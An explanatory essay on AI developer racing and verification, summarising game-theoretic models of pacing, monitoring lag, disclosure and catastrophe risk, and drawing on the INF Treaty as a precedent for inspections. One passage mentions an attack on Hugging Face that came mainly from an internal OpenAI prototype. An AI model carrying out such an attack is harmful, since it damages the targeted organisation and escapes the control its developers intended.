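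A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. The danger depends only on the more capable company. Pacing means staying level with the threshold as it advances.

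A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β. Suppose that α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 1/2. An extra unit of capability then multiplies a company's own profits by about 7.4 and divides its rival's by about 2.7. Suppose also that the hazard, the rate at which disaster occurs, is the same everywhere above the threshold. At a hazard of 0.5, disaster would occur after 2 units of time on average.

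The outcome depends on whether the hazard is above or below two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, which are 0.5 and 1 in this example:

- Below 0.5, only racing lasts. A company can always secure at least what joint racing would give it, simply by racing, and at this level of danger that is worth more than joint pacing.
- Between 0.5 and 1, either can last. Both companies prefer joint pacing, but a company whose rival will race regardless does best to race too.
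- Above 1, only pacing lasts. A company that was ahead would rather slow down to the threshold for a while, even if its rival kept racing.

Faster safety progress favours pacing. If *g* rose from 1/2 to 3/4, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and companies facing a hazard of 0.6 would move from the middle region to the region where only pacing lasts. Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety progress as given. If developers could speed it up by sharing their safety research, that disclosure might help more than closer monitoring.

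The companies also have to start near the threshold. At a hazard of 0.8 and a discount rate of 3, if two evenly matched companies have raced past the threshold for more than about 0.1 units of time, they would keep racing under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. Waiting for safety to catch up would slow their growth and leave them exposed to disaster in the meantime. Some AI developers may already think they are in that position.

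### How late can the news be?

In the model described so far, each company sees the other's capability immediately. In practice, developers keep new systems to themselves for a while, so Fudenberg and Koh add a monitoring lag, *L*, between a system's development and its deployment, when the rival first sees it. They assume that a new system earns profits and creates danger only once the company deploys it.

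Companies in the middle region can sustain pacing with a threat. Each paces as long as it has seen nothing but pacing, and races forever after any departure. A company that departs can race unseen for *L* units of time and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps after its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh write the value of doing this as B(*L*). With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard λ, their formula becomes:

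B(*L*) = (1 − e^(−(1.5 + λ)*L*)) / (1.5 + λ) + e^(−(1.5 + λ)*L*) / (2 + λ)

The first term is the value of profits earned while the rival still paces, and the second is the value of profits earned after the rival notices and both race. Joint pacing is worth 1/(3 − 1/2), or 0.4. A company therefore has no reason to stop pacing if B(*L*) is at most 0.4.

At a hazard of 0.8, racing is worth 0.357 if the rival responds at once, 0.386 if the lag is 0.2, and 0.410 if it is 0.5. It reaches 0.4 at a lag of about 0.35, which is the longest that pacing can survive. The same calculation at other hazards gives:

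| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last | As a share of the average time to disaster when racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 55% |
| 1 or more | Any lag | Any share |

Companies that face less danger need faster news, because they have less to fear from a race. If one unit of time were a year, the three middle lags would be about one, four and seven months. But a discount rate of 3 would then make a profit due in a year worth only 5 per cent of the same profit today, and no real company is nearly that impatient. So the table shows how the tolerable lag changes with danger, but it can't be used to estimate how many weeks of lag AI developers could tolerate.

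Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR. Their assumption that a model is harmless before deployment is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face, which came mainly from a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An internal model can also help build its successor, so a secret lead may be worth more than B(*L*) allows. Both points suggest that real companies would need faster news than the formula implies.

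### Who goes first?

A short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag, however short. If two companies are level and one slows down, it loses ground without reducing the danger, which depends on the company that is still racing. Even if evaluators reported every day that both companies were racing, neither would have a reason to stop.

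The lag result also assumes a short shared history. It is common knowledge that both companies have been pacing for a period as long as the lag, so neither has to wonder whether the other built up a hidden lead just before the game began. AI developers would have to start from a well-known past of racing, and each may have models that its rivals have not seen.

A public starting date could separate the two periods. Evaluators could first record what each developer already had, and everyone would count restraint from that date. But until the first reports came in, each developer would still have to trust the others.

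An extension of the example shows how much trust it would need. Suppose a company thinks its rival will either pace from the starting date or race from then on. If it paces and then sees that the rival has raced, it races too. At a hazard of 0.8, the company does better to pace if its confidence in the rival is above these levels:

| Lag before the first news | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% |
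| 0.05 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.2 | 78% |
| 0.3 | 94% |

Faster disclosure can therefore replace a lot of trust. When news is slow, a company has to be almost certain that its rival will show restraint before it holds back itself, but with very fast news it can hold back even if it thinks the rival will probably race. This calculation leaves out the option of racing until the rival has proved its restraint, which faster news made more attractive in *Racing to Ruin*. It also assumes the company knows that the rival will follow one of two simple plans.

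Disclosure helps less with choosing the date. An evaluator can confirm that developer A plans to slow down on 1 March, and a registry can show the plan to everyone. A rival that reads it knows what A will do if others join, but still has to guess whether the others will join. Without a precedent to follow, developers need a convener to announce one date to all of them.

### Publishing the findings themselves

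A shared history also gives developers something to lose by racing. Another way to discourage racing is to reduce what it wins.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. The results are:

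| | Computing spent on capability research | Time taken | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One laboratory alone follows that rule | 0.06% for it, 35% for its rivals | Differs by laboratory | 57% |

A month's delay reduces the danger to everyone, but each laboratory counts only the third of that reduction that comes from its own models. Delay also lowers its chance of winning the market, so the laboratories race. In the example, a racing laboratory accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

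In Gan's model, both reasons for racing disappear if every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. No laboratory can get ahead of the others, and because each one's research speeds up all three, each has to weigh all the danger it adds. The laboratories then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing a speed limit.

Audits of safety work have a much smaller effect. If every laboratory had to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety research instead of 5 per cent, racing laboratories would put the remaining 75 per cent into capability research. The probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

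Gan stresses that these figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories would devote half their computing power to research. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, the common rule still reduces it, to 4 per cent, but the size of the effect changes a lot.

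Gan also does not claim that transparency is self-enforcing. If two laboratories publish everything and the third withholds one discovery, the third has the others' findings as well as its own. An evaluator would have to confirm that a laboratory had withheld nothing, which is harder than checking what it published. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors and people who want to misuse them, and the model covers neither group.

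Developers could share less and still have something to lose. *The IAEA Solution* studies a pact in which a leader shares some of its discoveries with a laggard, which in return agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Under some conditions the pact is self-enforcing. The laggard can expect to lose access to new discoveries if it breaks the agreement, so it has something at stake from the first day, even if it has little track record.

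### An agreement that weakens with age

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, tests whether monitoring can hold two rival countries to a pause. In the main example, keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, and an open race is worth 1 to each. If one country secretly advances and its rival does not respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither would pause without monitoring.

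A country caught cheating in time falls back to the open race. It risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7, so it has no reason to cheat if its chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. Neither country needs a good record for this to work.

The longer the pause lasts, though, the less time the leader would have to find out about cheating and respond, because the countries keep adding computing power and a cheat could catch up faster. The leader would have 12 months at the start, but less than six after two years. Closer monitoring can make up for the shorter window, but after 18.9 months it would cost more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, there would be no pause.

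Gan calls this example illustrative too, and mutual racing is again an equilibrium alongside the pause. Companies that have cooperated for years usually have more reason to expect cooperation in the next year, but the example shows that an agreement that rests only on monitoring can become harder to keep while everyone is complying. The parties to such an agreement would have to improve the monitoring over time, or use the early months to build another reason to trust each other.

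### When knowing more makes a race worse

Disclosure can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and the team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

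How much risk the teams take depends on what they know about their capabilities and how much they mind losing to each other. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ranges from 0 to 2, and losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster | 0% | 33% | 42% |
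| Capability ranges from 0 to 1, and the rival's success is worth half as much as one's own | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows no team's capability, including its own, has an average chance of winning and can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks. When every team's capability is public, even a strong team cuts corners if its rival is close behind. Whether publicity is worse than private knowledge therefore depends on how hostile the teams are and how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust if the teams need an agreement.

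*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model, so the team with the higher score usually wins, but not always. Public knowledge of capabilities is then riskier than private knowledge only if the teams are hostile and a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Otherwise it is safer, because teams that find they are far apart have less reason to compete. In the paper's main illustration, public knowledge becomes riskier when a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time.

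The Cold War provides an example of each effect. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories turned them out like sausages. The United States built up its own force quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, compared with its own 40. A check that both sides trusted might have prevented some of that race. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 had the opposite effect. It showed the United States that it had a close rival in space, and the government sped up a satellite programme it had allowed to fall behind.

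These models reach a different conclusion from Fudenberg and Koh's because each team chooses only once. A team that learns its rival is close can only adjust its own safety. Fudenberg and Koh's companies choose repeatedly, so each can accelerate in response to a rival, and that prospect deters the rival from accelerating in the first place. The information also differs, since teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn who is ahead, whereas the companies in the pacing agreement need to know whether a rival has broken it.

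Disclosure is therefore most likely to backfire when rivals are closely matched and hostile, a small lead decides the race, and they have no agreement that the disclosed information could help enforce. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) similarly finds that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

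Leading American AI developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first condition probably holds. It is less clear whether a small lead is decisive. Customers can switch to a better model next year, but nobody could switch if the first superintelligence ended the competition. Evaluators could limit the danger by reporting whether a developer is within an agreed limit without revealing how close it is to its rivals. They should probably not publish a ranking before there is an agreement to monitor.

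### Inspectors at the factory gates

By the 1980s, most of the shared history between the United States and the Soviet Union gave them reason to distrust each other. They still agreed to let each other's inspectors in under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. The treaty banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the 1991 deadline.

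Each side first declared what it had, and inspectors from the other side checked the declarations at the sites. Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes this kind of agreed starting point. Inspectors then watched missiles being destroyed and could visit declared sites at short notice. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and monitored what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

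The treaty shows that rivals with a bad history can rely on checks, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so quickly or with no useful history at all. It took six years to negotiate. Formal talks began in November 1981, the Soviet side walked out two years later, and the talks resumed only in 1985. Conditions also changed greatly during that time, when Gorbachev came to power. The two countries had been signing arms agreements since 1972, so their negotiators knew the procedures and each other. In 1986 the Soviet Union had also accepted inspections of military exercises on its territory.

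The INF inspections gave both sides practice that disclosure on paper cannot. Each side learned how to receive foreign inspectors, what the inspectors could photograph and how to settle disputes on the spot. The agency that the United States created for these inspections later carried out inspections under START, a treaty on longer-range weapons. AI developers could gain some of the same experience from regular visits by evaluators, provided that staff from rival companies also rehearse together what they would do in an incident, since an evaluator who works separately inside each company gives them no practice with one another.

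The INF Treaty was in one respect easier to verify than an AI slowdown would be. It banned a whole class of missiles, so any such missile found after the deadline was a violation. Under a slowdown, AI developers would keep their chips and continue doing research, and inspectors would have to judge whether they were doing too much restricted research.

The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as the two sides had agreed. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the two governments never settled the dispute. The United States, which also complained that the treaty did not bind China, withdrew in August 2019. The parties' 31 years of experience with the treaty did not save it once their interests had changed and no inspectors were in place.

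Agreements like this are also rare. Gan cites an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. AI developers face a similar problem when an evaluator who checks their training runs also learns how to copy those runs.

### Can checks stand in for trust?

Checks have one advantage over a company's record, which can go out of date when its owners or methods change. A monthly report on the company's training runs describes what it is doing now. If its rivals get the report in time to respond, even an untrustworthy company has reason to hold back. On this view, trust is only a substitute for good monitoring, and the INF Treaty shows that two rivals can cooperate with little trust.

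The opposing view is that disclosure is itself a fragile form of cooperation. In late 2026, developers were still negotiating what their evaluators could see and publish. A developer that planned to race could first restrict that access and cite a leak as the reason. Its rivals would have to judge whether it was acting in bad faith, and for that they would want a long record of its past conduct. A law guaranteeing evaluators' access would answer much of this objection, but no developer can create one alone.

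Detection must also be followed by a response. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, does not settle how to respond when inspectors find a violation. In most of the models here, the response is to resume racing, and that threat works only if the other side believes it. In Gan's example of two countries, the threat is credible because the victim of cheating recovers 1.2 by racing and loses 0.8 in extra costs and danger. If the victim valued its survival, apart from any strategic advantage, more than three times as highly as the example assumes, it would lose more than it recovered and would stay paused. A developer well known for fearing disaster may also struggle to make the threat credible. A fine or a cut in computing power would be more believable, because neither requires the victim to do something it considers reckless.

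The case for replacing shared history with verifiable disclosure is weakest at the start, when no reports have arrived and everyone expects racing. Even perfect monitoring gives no developer a reason to slow down first. The case improves once developers have a common date, a verified account of what each already has, and evaluators they cannot easily dismiss. Checks can then serve most of the purposes of a shared history, and each report adds to that history.

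Developers might not have that long, because one of them might be able to end the rivalry with a single breakthrough. In that case, a report that arrived afterwards would be useless, and so would the memory of ten years of good behaviour. Rivals would have to learn of the attempt before it succeeded. They would need evaluators who could see training plans and either stop a training run or alert someone who could. No developer had agreed to this by early December 2026.
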